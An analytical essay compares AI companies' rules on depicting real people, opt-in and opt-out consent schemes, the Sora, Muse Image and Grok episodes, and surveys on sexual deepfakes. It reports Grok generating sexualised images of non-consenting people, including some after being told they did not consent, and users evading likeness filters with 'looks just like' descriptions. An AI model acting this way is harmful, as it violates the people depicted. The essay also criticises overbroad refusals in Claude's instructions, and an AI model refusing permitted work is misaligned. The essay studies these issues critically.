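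Rules on impersonation are also narrower than rules on depiction. Impersonating someone normally means pretending to be them or to speak for them. The fake video with real words fits, since it presents the minister as addressing the public. The food-bank photograph fits poorly because it isn't presented as coming from the senator and is more like a false news report about her. To forbid the photograph, Google would have to rely on its general ban on "deceptive actions", whereas Anthropic's clause on misleading information about a person fits it exactly.

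### Agreement on sexual images of real people

The companies agree most closely on sexual images. All four policies forbid them, even when they are labelled or kept private. Anthropic forbids users from creating, distributing or threatening to share non-consensual intimate imagery, and from building tools to produce it. Making such an image therefore breaches both Anthropic's policy and the European Union's ban, even if nobody else sees it.

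The policies differ when the person depicted consents. Suppose an adult performer wants an explicit AI-made picture of herself. OpenAI's usage policies forbid only "non-consensual" intimate content, so that clause doesn't cover her picture, although the company's models may still refuse to make it. Anthropic and Google would forbid the picture anyway, because they ban sexually explicit material in general. Anthropic's ban covers sex acts, fetish content and erotic chats, and Google's covers content made for pornography or sexual gratification. These bans also apply to invented characters, so the reason for them cannot be that the content wrongs the person shown.

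SpaceXSI forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", altering someone's likeness to put them in an intimate or sexual context, and depicting likenesses of persons "in a pornographic manner". None of these phrases mentions consent. Taken literally, they would forbid the performer's picture of herself, which suggests that the ground is degradation. But SpaceXSI presents them as examples of violating someone's privacy or right of publicity, and a person who asks for a picture of herself violates neither. On that reading, the ground is consent. The company could settle the question by adding a few words on whether consent matters.

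Much of this wording is recent. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect that January, already forbade pornographic likenesses, defamation and violations of privacy or publicity rights. It did not specifically mention undressing people, impersonating them or putting them in a false light, but it broadly forbade misleading people about the nature and source of outputs, including images.

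### Bans on humiliation and exemptions for satire

Political cartoons routinely humiliate and insult people. Rules on deception don't cover such cartoons, but rules on degradation easily could. Anthropic forbids users to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals", and Google forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others".

Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" only from the clause on impersonation in its section on disinformation. Satirists hardly need the exemption there, because the clause covers only impersonation meant to mislead, and someone who clearly discloses a parody is not usually trying to mislead anybody. The ban on humiliation does threaten satire, but it has no such exemption.

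A sensible reviewer would probably not apply that ban to the cartoon. Anthropic places it in a section on "cruel, abusive, or psychologically harmful conduct", which suggests it is aimed at bullying rather than commentary on people in power. But the policy leaves this to the reviewer's judgement, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic can now restrict users if it suspects that they may have broken the rules, whereas the September 2025 version allowed this if it learned that they had. The company also added warnings and usage limits to its list of responses, so a user under suspicion won't necessarily lose access.

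Google's policy offers satirists a more general protection. The company "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harms. These exceptions could apply to any clause, including the one on insults, but they are entirely at Google's discretion, so a cartoonist cannot know in advance whether a particular drawing qualifies.

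OpenAI's usage policies have no exemption for satire, but satire has less need of one there. They forbid harassment, intimidation and defamation, and a single cartoon of a head of government is hard to describe as any of these. They mention shaming only in relation to minors' bodies and appearance. The flat ban on "impersonation" is more of a problem for a comedian who wants an AI-made impression of a president's voice. OpenAI lists impersonation among kinds of deceit, which suggests that the ban doesn't cover comic impressions, but a comedian has to infer that.

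SpaceXSI forbids "depicting a person in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light", again with no exception for satire. If the company means the American tort of false light, the cartoon needs no exemption, because nobody would believe from it that the prime minister wears a nappy. The rule would then cover the fake tirade but not the flattering photograph of the senator.

In ordinary English, though, showing someone in a false light could mean showing them doing anything they never did. On that reading, the clause would forbid the cartoon, the photograph and even the friend in armour. The legal meaning is more plausible, because SpaceXSI lists the clause under privacy and publicity rights and pairs it with defamation. But most chatbot users have never heard of the tort, and the policy doesn't explain it.

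### Fiction and Claude's instructions

Anthropic's policy is the only one of the four that explicitly permits fiction. The labelled crime story about the singer should usually be acceptable under it, because the story doesn't mislead readers about her. Only the clause on humiliation might apply, if the story dwells on her cruelty.

Anthropic gives its own chatbot a stricter instruction. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the standing instructions for this version of Claude on the company's website and mobile apps from September 1. Under these instructions, Claude is happy to write creative content about fictional characters but "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures", with no exception for satire or clear disclosure. Claude also avoids persuasive writing that attributes invented quotations to real public figures.

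Preventing deception is an obvious reason for the rule on invented quotations, because readers might believe them. The broader rule on creative writing has no stated reason. It applies even if the story is labeled as fiction, the person depicted gives permission, or the plot is flattering. It could be a simple way to avoid hard decisions about which stories are defamatory or cruel, but it also rules out many harmless ones.

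The instruction is also odd because it protects public figures, who have the weakest claim to be left out of other people's stories, but doesn't mention private individuals. It therefore rules out a story about a famous singer but leaves one about the user's former schoolteacher to the general rules on bullying and privacy.

This is less of a contradiction than OpenAI's conflicting rules on uploaded pictures. A usage policy restricts what customers do, and a company can decline to write something its customers may write by other means. But the instructions apply to Anthropic's own apps, and a developer who builds a fiction-writing service on Claude supplies different ones, so the same model may accept a story there that it avoids in the app. An app user who reads the policy's line on disclosed fiction would have no reason to expect a refusal.

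### Elections and candidates

OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, even when the content is accurate and the candidate agreed to it. A senator's own staff could not use ChatGPT to produce an honest campaign poster of her. The reason for the ban therefore can't be deception, lack of consent or degradation. The clause forbids the food-bank photograph if her campaign made it, but only as a side effect of keeping OpenAI's tools out of campaigns.

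Anthropic's election rules target deception. They forbid content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet, including fabricated statements and endorsements and synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". The minister's clip with real words probably breaks this rule, because the minister never recorded it and it isn't labelled as synthetic, though adding a label would solve the problem. Rijo reports that the company has dropped an older ban on personalised vote targeting. Targeting voters is not in itself deceptive, so without that ban the election rules come closer to resting on deception alone.

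The word "false" is also badly chosen in the section's ban on "false or misleading information" about candidates and parties. A satirical story in which a candidate sells the moon is false but misleads nobody. Read literally, the ban covers that story, and the exemption for disclosed satire is in a different section. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, and could avoid it by forbidding only misleading information.

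Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns covers campaigns in which any single picture is a small part of the problem. Anthropic created it after finding that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It combines rules from four parts of the old policy and applies to commercial as well as political deception. It forbids users to impersonate real people to mislead others about who is speaking or how many people hold a view. Someone who copied a dozen real doctors' names and faces to promote a medicine would break this rule even if every post were medically accurate.

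Google's clause on politics covers misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes". That clearly includes a false polling date but not a fake depiction of the senator being kind at a food bank, which Google would have to forbid under its general ban on deception. SpaceXSI's policy has no clause on elections, but it does forbid fabricating endorsements, which would cover a fake clip of the singer backing a candidate.

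### The dead

Only Google's policy mentions dead people, and it protects them only against deceptive impersonation. A labelled video of Martin Luther King swearing would not breach that clause, although King's estate would find it just as disrespectful as an unlabelled one. Google's complaint form is also unlikely to help the estate, since it depends on a selfie from the person shown.

The consent rules are hard to apply to someone who has died. OpenAI's service terms require consent from "any person" whose likeness a user reproduces from an uploaded picture. If that includes the dead, nobody may animate a photograph of a dead great-grandmother unless her heirs can consent for her. If it doesn't, the clause did not protect King. The phrase "all necessary rights" may help his estate, because some American states let heirs control commercial use of a dead person's likeness, but that control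 protects property more than respect for the dead.

### Subjects that a policy does not mention

A company can block depictions that its published policies don't forbid. OpenAI paused all videos depicting King, although it had no published rule on depicting the dead. It reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

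Filters can also be stricter than the written rules. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block some outputs in real time and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Rijo found no such statement in the previous version, which said Anthropic might block requests that broke the policy. A user whose satirical poem is blocked therefore can't tell from the block alone whether the poem broke a rule or the filter was too strict.

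Some policies also allow exceptions, and the person depicted has no say in them. OpenAI can grant individual partners exceptions for uses it considers beneficial, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. SpaceXSI lets people bypass its safeguards if they belong to an official testing team or have the company's written consent.

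## Who has to act, the person shown or the person making the image

Most people who appear in AI-made pictures never hear about the request, so a rule that depends on their consent has to specify what their silence means. Under opt-in, silence counts as refusal and users have to wait until the person agrees, while under opt-out it counts as consent and the person has to object to prevent the picture. A company can also ask users to declare that the person consented, which lets users answer for someone who may know nothing about the picture.

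| System | Who has to act | What the company can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The person shown, before any picture | That the person signed up | Whether they would accept each later picture |
| Opt-out | The person shown, if they object | That the objector is who they claim to be | Whether anyone else knows they have a choice |
| User's declaration | The person making the picture | That the user made the declaration | Whether it is true |

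When someone opted in to Sora, OpenAI's video app, by recording a "character", the company had direct evidence that they had agreed to some use of their likeness. But letting friends use the character did not mean agreeing to every video those friends might make. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, people could review and delete videos that featured their character. OpenAI also set its own limits on embarrassing uses and major changes to a person's appearance, which it would not have needed if opting in had made every video acceptable.

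Sora users could also upload a photograph of somebody else after declaring that the person had consented. The man in the private sexual image case would readily make a false declaration. Requiring the declaration still makes the rule clear to honest users and gives the company clear grounds to ban anyone who lies. OpenAI also applied stricter safeguards to uploaded photographs of people than to characters, and watermarked every shared video made from those photographs.

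With an opt-out, the company has to confirm the objector's identity, since otherwise a prankster could opt someone else out. It then has to recognise that person in later requests, including those that describe a face without naming anyone. It also can't tell why other people haven't objected, since a singer who stays silent may be flattered, indifferent or unaware.

### ChatGPT's opt-out list

OpenAI designed the filters on its older DALL·E image generators to block every picture of a public figure. In March 2025 it added a new generator to ChatGPT and dropped that block for adults. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the change could help with education, history, satire and political speech. The filters still covered erotic and hateful material, among other things, and public figures who didn't want to be depicted could opt out.

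Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang was mainly concerned about users whom the company refused, not about complaints from people in pictures. Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what others may create, or who is "important enough" to need special treatment. An opt-out list lets anyone the models can depict decide for themselves. Jang also thought that companies worry about the harm a picture might do and forget the jokes and useful pictures that never get made.

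The opt-out list does not remove the difficulty raised by the argument about importance, which is that no clear line separates public figures from everyone else. OpenAI offered the opt-out form to "public figures" in its July 2025 guidance, so someone still had to decide who counted. People also need to know that the model can draw them before they have reason to opt out. A president can safely assume that it can, but a regional newsreader might have to check by asking ChatGPT for a picture of herself.

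OpenAI's tests give some idea of how often refusals block permitted requests. When the company let ChatGPT refuse requests in addition to the image filters, the share of safe results on hostile testers' prompts rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests that the system accepted fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, the share accepted fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. These results cover all subjects, not just public figures, but they suggest that a moderately stricter filter blocks few permitted requests from most users. A complete ban on depicting public figures would block more.

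The opt-out treats depiction as a matter of consent and leaves deception to other rules. A fake photograph of a senator is just as misleading if she never fills in the opt-out form.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how the opt-out list works. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. ChatGPT produced images of about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. When it refused, a user could not tell whether the person had opted out or a filter had reacted to the combination of a name and a protest.

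### Bryan Cranston and the performers' complaint

OpenAI chose the opposite default for its Sora app, launched on September 30, 2025. Living people could appear only if they opted in. When Columbia Journalism Review asked why Sora was stricter than ChatGPT, the company cited the concerns that hyperrealistic video and audio raise about likeness, misuse and deception.

Users nevertheless made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA (2025), the American actors' union, which issued a joint statement with him, OpenAI and several talent agencies on October 20. The statement described the videos as made without consent or compensation. In TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, Cranston said he was worried for all performers whose work and identity others could misuse. Labelling the videos as fake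 would not have resolved this complaint, which was about consent and, secondarily, compensation.

OpenAI expressed regret and called the videos unintentional. It strengthened its safeguards against copying voices and likenesses without express consent, and promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*. Sora had required living people to opt in from the start, so these changes improved enforcement of an existing rule.

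Enforcing an opt-in is difficult because the software has to recognize that the man in a video is Cranston. Graves (2025) observes in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* that users have often got around controls on famous cartoon characters by describing a character who "looks just like" the one they want. The same trick would presumably work for some faces. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, made deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release.

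When filters miss cases like these, an opt-in works like an opt-out, because the person has no protection until they find the video and complain. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, had already said that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material, as MPR News (2025) reported. Cranston had a union and the talent agencies to press his case, but a schoolteacher would have to rely on OpenAI's promise to answer complaints quickly.

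### Martin Luther King Jr. and his estate

Sora's opt-in rule covered only the living, so users could depict dead people without asking anyone. They made many videos of Martin Luther King Jr. According to PC Gamer, one showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and another showed him fighting Malcolm X. His estate objected that such videos were disrespectful, which led OpenAI to pause all depictions of King a few days before the statement with Cranston. The estate was objecting to degradation, so its complaint would hold even if no viewer had believed the videos.

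OpenAI based its remedy on consent. It paused respectful depictions of King along with the insulting ones, and it invited the representatives of other dead public figures to ask for the same treatment. Sora therefore needed a living actor's permission, but it could depict a dead person unless the family objected. The opt-out did not protect dead people whose families did not know about the app or had nobody to write to the company.

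Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had not made clear whom it would count as a public or historical figure, or whether families would have to apply case by case. Graves was more worried about the precedent for living people, and imagined President Trump threatening an AI company's data centre deals because its videos treated him unfairly. OpenAI's statement with the estate gave such an objection some support in principle, because it said that public figures should ultimately control how others use their likeness. If OpenAI applied that principle to ChatGPT, the humiliating cartoon would be available only until the prime minister objected.

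### Meta's Muse Image

In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image model with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reported that account holders who did not want this had to opt out. Tutor (2026), in *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*, adds that people saw no pop-up about the setting and had to take several steps to turn it off. Axios wrote that Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, but Android Authority reported that Meta had said it would. Even with a notice, people would have learned of a picture only after someone had made it.

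The critics mostly complained about consent. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to obtain clear, documented consent first, and SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. Those protections address degradation and deception, so they would not satisfy someone who objected to appearing in strangers' pictures at all.

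Meta withdrew the Instagram feature on July 10, three days after launching it. The company said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

Meta could have argued that its users had already agreed. Instagram's terms give the company a licence to modify what people post and to create new works from it, and Tutor concludes that Meta acted within its rights. But a licence to use a photograph is a poor substitute for the agreement of the person in it. Few people accepting those terms could have foreseen this use. The person shown may not be the account holder, since a holiday photograph can include friends who have no say over the account's settings.

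Tutor also points out that people could already save someone's photograph and upload it to an image generator. Meta only made this easier. But uploading a stranger's photograph to ChatGPT to make a new picture of that person breaks OpenAI's service terms, which require express consent. A Muse Image user who tagged a stranger was using the feature as Meta intended, because Meta had already treated the stranger's silence as consent.

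### What became of these rules

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure also ended the app's system of revocable permissions for characters.

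OpenAI's current rules do not generally forbid ChatGPT users from depicting public figures without asking them, as long as the picture could not pass as authentic and does not start from an uploaded photograph. The usage policies and service terms do not mention an opt-out list, and neither does the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the generator OpenAI released in September 2026. Public figures therefore cannot learn from these documents whether they can still opt out. In a tutorial on image generation, OpenAI advises users to make sure they have permission to use a real person's likeness, which would make opting out unnecessary for public figures if everyone followed it.

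OpenAI's image generator still depicts politicians. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports an October test in which the generator illustrated false claims about US midterm candidates 80% of the time. That month, OpenAI began producing cartoons instead of realistic pictures when users ask for scenes of election interference or images that might discourage voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that this makes people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence and leaves room for social commentary. The change addresses deception and does not depend on whether anyone in the picture consented.

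### Whether silence should count as permission

The main argument for opt-out is that people rarely agree to be criticised. If prime ministers had to approve cartoons of themselves in advance, almost no unflattering ones would get made. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares AI tools to the printing press because they make satire, commentary and art cheaper to produce. Opt-in would also stop many harmless pictures. A famous singer could not answer thousands of fans who each asked permission to make a picture of her riding a bicycle, even if she would not have minded the pictures.

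Opt-out protects commentary only until its target objects. A prime minister's office could fill in a form in a few minutes, and cartoons of the prime minister would then be as unavailable as under opt-in. The politicians who most dislike mockery would probably opt out first. Jang's wish to treat everyone equally makes this worse, because it gives the prime minister the same veto as a private person. To protect political commentary, a company has to allow some depictions even when the person shown has refused.

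The strongest objection to opt-out is the work it creates for the people shown. Under an opt-in rule, a user who wants a picture of someone has to ask that person once, whereas opt-out requires the person to find out which companies can depict them, find each company's form and do it again when a new generator appears. Politicians and film stars have staff for this, but a regional newsreader doesn't, and she may not learn that any forms exist until a picture has embarrassed her.

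Silence can be a form of agreement when people know what they are being asked and can easily speak up, as when the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects. Most Instagram users were not in that position in July 2026. An opt-out is more accurately described as a decision that a certain kind of picture doesn't need consent, combined with an offer to stop if the person minds. That seems reasonable for the singer on a bicycle but not for a sexual image of her, and OpenAI kept its filters against sexual deepfakes when it introduced the opt-out list. De Ruiter's view that a deepfake is wrong mainly if its subject would object supports this distinction, because it gives a company reason to choose the default that matches what most people would probably say.

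Commentators also disagree about whether the law should set the default. In Cato Institute's *Meta’s AI Image Tool Pullback Shows the Market — Not Government — Should Police* (2026), Inserra argues that Meta's quick retreat shows companies abandon tools people don't want. Tutor, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, thinks Instagram users were lucky and may not be next time. Meta was under unusual pressure because the people it had exposed were its own users. Many people whom ChatGPT can depict are not OpenAI's customers, so they cannot put pressure on the company by leaving.

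Public opinion seems to favour consent, at least in general terms. In an August 2025 survey of Americans, 84% agreed that people should be protected, by law or otherwise, from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and appearance, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025). But the statement did not specify whether silence counts as authorisation, so a company with an opt-out could claim that it does. Support might also have been lower if the statement had mentioned satire.

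### Consent on behalf of the dead

A dead person cannot opt in or out, so any consent has to come from someone else. Relatives are the obvious choice, but they can have different kinds of authority. Zelda Williams wrote of AI clips of her father, the actor Robin Williams, that "it's NOT what he'd want", according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. She was giving evidence of what he would have chosen, much as relatives do when doctors ask them about an unconscious patient. Her evidence matters because she knew him, and a great-grandchild born after his death could not provide it.

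A daughter might also object to clips of her dead father because they upset her. That is a good reason for strangers to stop sending them to her, but it does not depend on what her father wanted. Some heirs also own commercial rights in a dead person's likeness. They can sell those rights to a company that never dealt with the person and would have no special insight into what that person would have accepted.

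Relatives may also disagree with each other, or dispute a film-maker's claim to have their consent, as happened over Anthony Bourdain's synthetic voice. A company that accepts any relative's objection will block some pictures the dead person would have liked, while accepting any relative's permission will allow some the person would have hated.

Story and Jenkins argue that whether distributing a sexual deepfake of a dead person is inherently objectionable depends on how long ago the person died. Their general theory, which bases the wrong of deepfakes on people's interest in managing their relationships, suggests a reason. Shortly after a death, friends and children still have a relationship of sorts with the person they remember, and a fake can interfere with it, but two centuries later nobody who knew the person is still alive.

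King falls between these extremes. He died in 1968, 57 years before the Sora videos, but one of his daughters publicly objected to AI clips of him. A fixed cut-off would treat him like an unknown man who died on the same day, although far more people have an idea of King that a fake could distort. His importance also gives the public a stronger interest in depicting him, sometimes critically. The time since a death is therefore more useful for weighing a family's wishes than for setting a date after which anything is allowed.

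The worst King videos would have been unacceptable even with his family's consent. If the estate had licensed the clip with the monkey noises, the clip would still have been racist mockery, and it would have insulted living Black people, for whom King's heirs cannot consent. An estate's refusal is also a weak reason to block a labelled classroom video of King reading from a letter he published, but OpenAI's pause covered that too.

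## Sexual content

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, tested whether the public thinks deception is the only thing wrong with sexual deepfakes. They asked a representative sample of American adults about pornographic and non-pornographic deepfakes, some of them labeled as fictional. If deception were the only problem, a label that viewers believed would remove most of the objection.

Participants considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, although a label did make non-pornographic videos seem substantially less wrong. Non-pornographic videos also seemed substantially less wrong when they showed something that was not inherently defamatory, rather than something like illegal drug use.

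In a follow-up study, participants judged making and spreading pornographic deepfakes to be as harmful as spreading genuine intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should treat bans on the two kinds of image alike under the First Amendment, instead of handling pornographic deepfakes under defamation law, which requires a falsehood. They think defamation law is probably the only legal route against other deepfakes.

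People who distrust labels might give the same answers even if they cared only about deception. They would have some reason for their distrust, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that many viewers who accepted that a confession was fake were still influenced by it. But distrust of labels should have affected the non-pornographic videos too, and the label helped with those. A ceiling effect is harder to rule out, because participants who thought both versions of a pornographic video deserved the worst possible score could not record that one was worse.

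The labelling result therefore counts strongly against deception as the main ground for restricting sexual images. It does not show whether people object to the lack of consent, the sexual content or both.

### Consent and sexual content together

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence on that question in *Violation of my body*. They asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The maker was a stranger or an intimate partner, and wanted to harm the respondent, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure. The video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. Combining these possibilities gave 18 scenarios, and each respondent rated three. The paper mistakenly describes Kugler and Pace's participants as British.

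| Video made secretly by an intimate partner | Respondents who found making it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Respondent performs a sexual act, for the partner's sexual pleasure | 82% |
| Respondent says something, for entertainment | 45% |
| Respondent plays a sport, for entertainment | 32% |

Only about 50 people rated each scenario, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the first row differs from the others in purpose. But the gap is large, and 82% was the lowest figure for any of the six sexual scenarios. Nobody had consented to any of these videos, so missing consent cannot fully explain the gap.

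Sexual content cannot by itself explain why people object to synthetic sexual videos made in secret. Of the 154 people who rated such a video made by a partner, none considered it totally acceptable, but 116 considered it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images when both partners consent. Most of them therefore did not object to sexual images as such, even though a real image reveals more of someone's body than a synthetic one does. This fits the reply to Räsänen that sexual content strengthens a person's claim to decide how they are depicted, and that consent settles whether the maker respected that claim.

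The survey also comes close to testing the private sexual image. Respondents had to assume that they would never know the video existed, and they rated making it separately from sharing it. Most still objected. One called it "a violation of my body". Others thought privacy mattered. One was fine with a partner's video as long as it stayed unshared, and another pointed out that nobody can stop a stranger from writing down or drawing a fantasy. The survey doesn't match Öhman's case exactly, because Brigham and colleagues did not guarantee that the video could never leak.

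Respondents were more forgiving of partners than of strangers, but only when the partner meant no harm. They also judged a video made for sexual pleasure less harshly than one made to hurt the person depicted, but this difference disappeared once the maker shared the video.

### Ten countries and some disagreements

For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States. They asked respondents how far they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a fake video of them without permission, such as fake porn. In every country, the median answer was the strongest possible disagreement.

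Respondents wanted to criminalise sharing deepfake pornography more than viewing it, by 0.68 points on average. They rated sharing genuine intimate images 0.27 points above sharing deepfakes of ordinary people, and secretly filming someone 0.56 points above making a deepfake. Kugler and Pace's participants saw no difference in harm between genuine and fake images. The two surveys asked different questions, and people can think two acts are equally harmful but want prison for only one.

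Fame made almost no difference to the answers in the survey by Umbach and colleagues, who had expected more lenience about celebrities. The gap was only 0.03 points, both for viewing a deepfake and for paying someone to make one. A British experiment with 290 participants, described in PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies* (2022), also varied whether the victim was famous. According to Brigham and colleagues, its participants judged deepfakes of celebrities, especially male ones, less harmful. The larger survey is better evidence about the public, and it gives companies no reason to protect celebrities less than other people from sexual images.

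CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports a British survey of 1,700 people, commissioned by the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, in which a quarter either accepted sexual deepfakes made without consent or were neutral about them. The figure would be more useful if it separated those two groups, since someone who chose "neutral" may not have thought about the issue.

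### What surveys can show about wrongness

Surveys can measure how common a moral judgement is and identify what changes it. Philosophers who write about private deepfakes have mostly had to guess at both. Brigham's survey helps by showing that a large majority of respondents share the judgement these philosophers are trying to explain.

But a common judgement can be wrong, as when most Americans told pollsters for decades that gay sex was immoral. Some of Brigham's respondents called the videos "gross" or "creepy", which expresses a reaction without giving a reason for it. Respondents most often cited lack of consent, which is a stronger objection because it doesn't depend on finding sex shameful.

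In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025), Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one of six synthetic nudes and asked them to imagine that someone had made it from a clothed photograph and shared it. The three female figures had different faces but identical bodies apart from skin tone. American participants rated the harm of creating the image at 4.11 out of 5 when the woman was white and 3.78 when she was Black. There was no comparable difference among British or Australian participants, or for male victims.

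Participants' ratings do not make a sexual deepfake of a Black woman any less wrong. A company that based its rules on how much harm the public perceives would build this bias into them. It would also protect men less than women, because participants rated male victims as less harmed. Surveys are more useful for testing explanations. Kugler and Pace, for example, added a label and checked whether people's judgements changed. Eaton and colleagues did not repeat that comparison, so the labelling result still needs to be replicated with today's far more realistic images.

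### What victims describe

People who have experienced sexual deepfake abuse can report harms that survey respondents only imagine. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), by Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, draws on interviews with 15 Australians who had experienced such abuse and 10 who had committed it. The abuse included making or sharing an image and threatening to do either.

Many of the victims' complaints had nothing to do with false beliefs. Poppy, a woman in the study, felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Others described anxiety over not knowing who had a copy. Several perpetrators knew their images were fake and treated them as entertainment among friends. One called it "just a bit of banter", and another said his group hadn't considered the woman's side because they assumed the image would never get back to her.

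Deception nevertheless made things worse for some victims. Someone posted sexual deepfakes of a woman called Taylor on a fake OnlyFans page, and one of her managers followed it, thinking it was her side hustle. Another victim, Stella, received images from a man who insisted that they showed her and that nobody would know otherwise. She dreaded having to prove to a male police officer that the body wasn't hers. Flynn and colleagues consider the burden of proving that images are fake distinctive of deepfakes, since victims of genuine leaked images don't face it.

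A visible label would have helped Taylor with her manager but done little for Poppy. Companies therefore have two reasons to restrict unlabelled sexual fakes, and one still applies when the fakes are labelled.

The interviews in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) show why consent to making an image isn't enough. One woman and her boyfriend had used an app to create videos of themselves kissing and hugging. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. She had agreed to a private joke, and he used it to humiliate her. The videos were also tame enough that most policies on intimate imagery might not have covered them.

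### Grok in January 2026

Since December 2024, users of the social network X have been able to use xAI's chatbot Grok in public conversations. A year later, xAI let it edit pictures. Anyone could then reply to a woman's holiday photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath.

Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that by January 2, Grok had also posted pictures of children in minimal clothing, apparently breaching xAI's own policy. Consent cannot justify sexual images of children, so those images raise none of the difficulties discussed here. At the peak that month, people used Grok to digitally undress other people thousands of times an hour, according to industry watchdogs cited in Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

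The Grok pictures were close to labelled sexual images produced on a mass scale. Readers could see the request above each picture, so hardly anyone following the thread would have mistaken it for a photograph. Someone could copy a picture and post it elsewhere as real, but the outcry was about Grok undressing people who hadn't agreed, and telling users that the pictures were fake would not have addressed that.

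X announced two restrictions on January 14. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that Grok's public account could no longer carry out "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to X. That wording could mean edits that put people in bikinis, or any edit to a picture of someone already wearing one. X also said it would block users from creating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", but only in places where such images are illegal, according to Channels TV (2026). A woman's protection under the second measure therefore depended on where the person making the picture was, which makes sense as a way to avoid prosecution but not as a way to respect her wishes.

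The restrictions worked only partly. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters prompted Grok and found that it still sometimes produced sexualised pictures after they had warned it that the subjects did not consent. Companies often can't find out whether someone consented, but here the reporters had told Grok. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, an account of the same test, adds that Grok's public account was producing fewer such images than before.

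A reporter from The Verge found that Grok would readily undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The reporter used photographs of himself, so the person shown had agreed, but Grok had no way to confirm that, and the website didn't require an account. Under a rule based on consent, Grok's failure was not checking whose photographs they were, whereas a rule based on degradation would have required it to refuse even after checking.

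The most systematic evidence comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They collected about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, after the restrictions, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged possible sexual images of real people, and a human annotator checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The other 1,469 requests were about somebody else, which suggests a lack of consent but cannot prove it.

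The confirmed requests came from 839 users, nine of whom made a fifth of them. Suspending persistent offenders could therefore prevent a worthwhile share of the abuse even without changes to the filters, though it would not have stopped the hundreds of people who asked only once.

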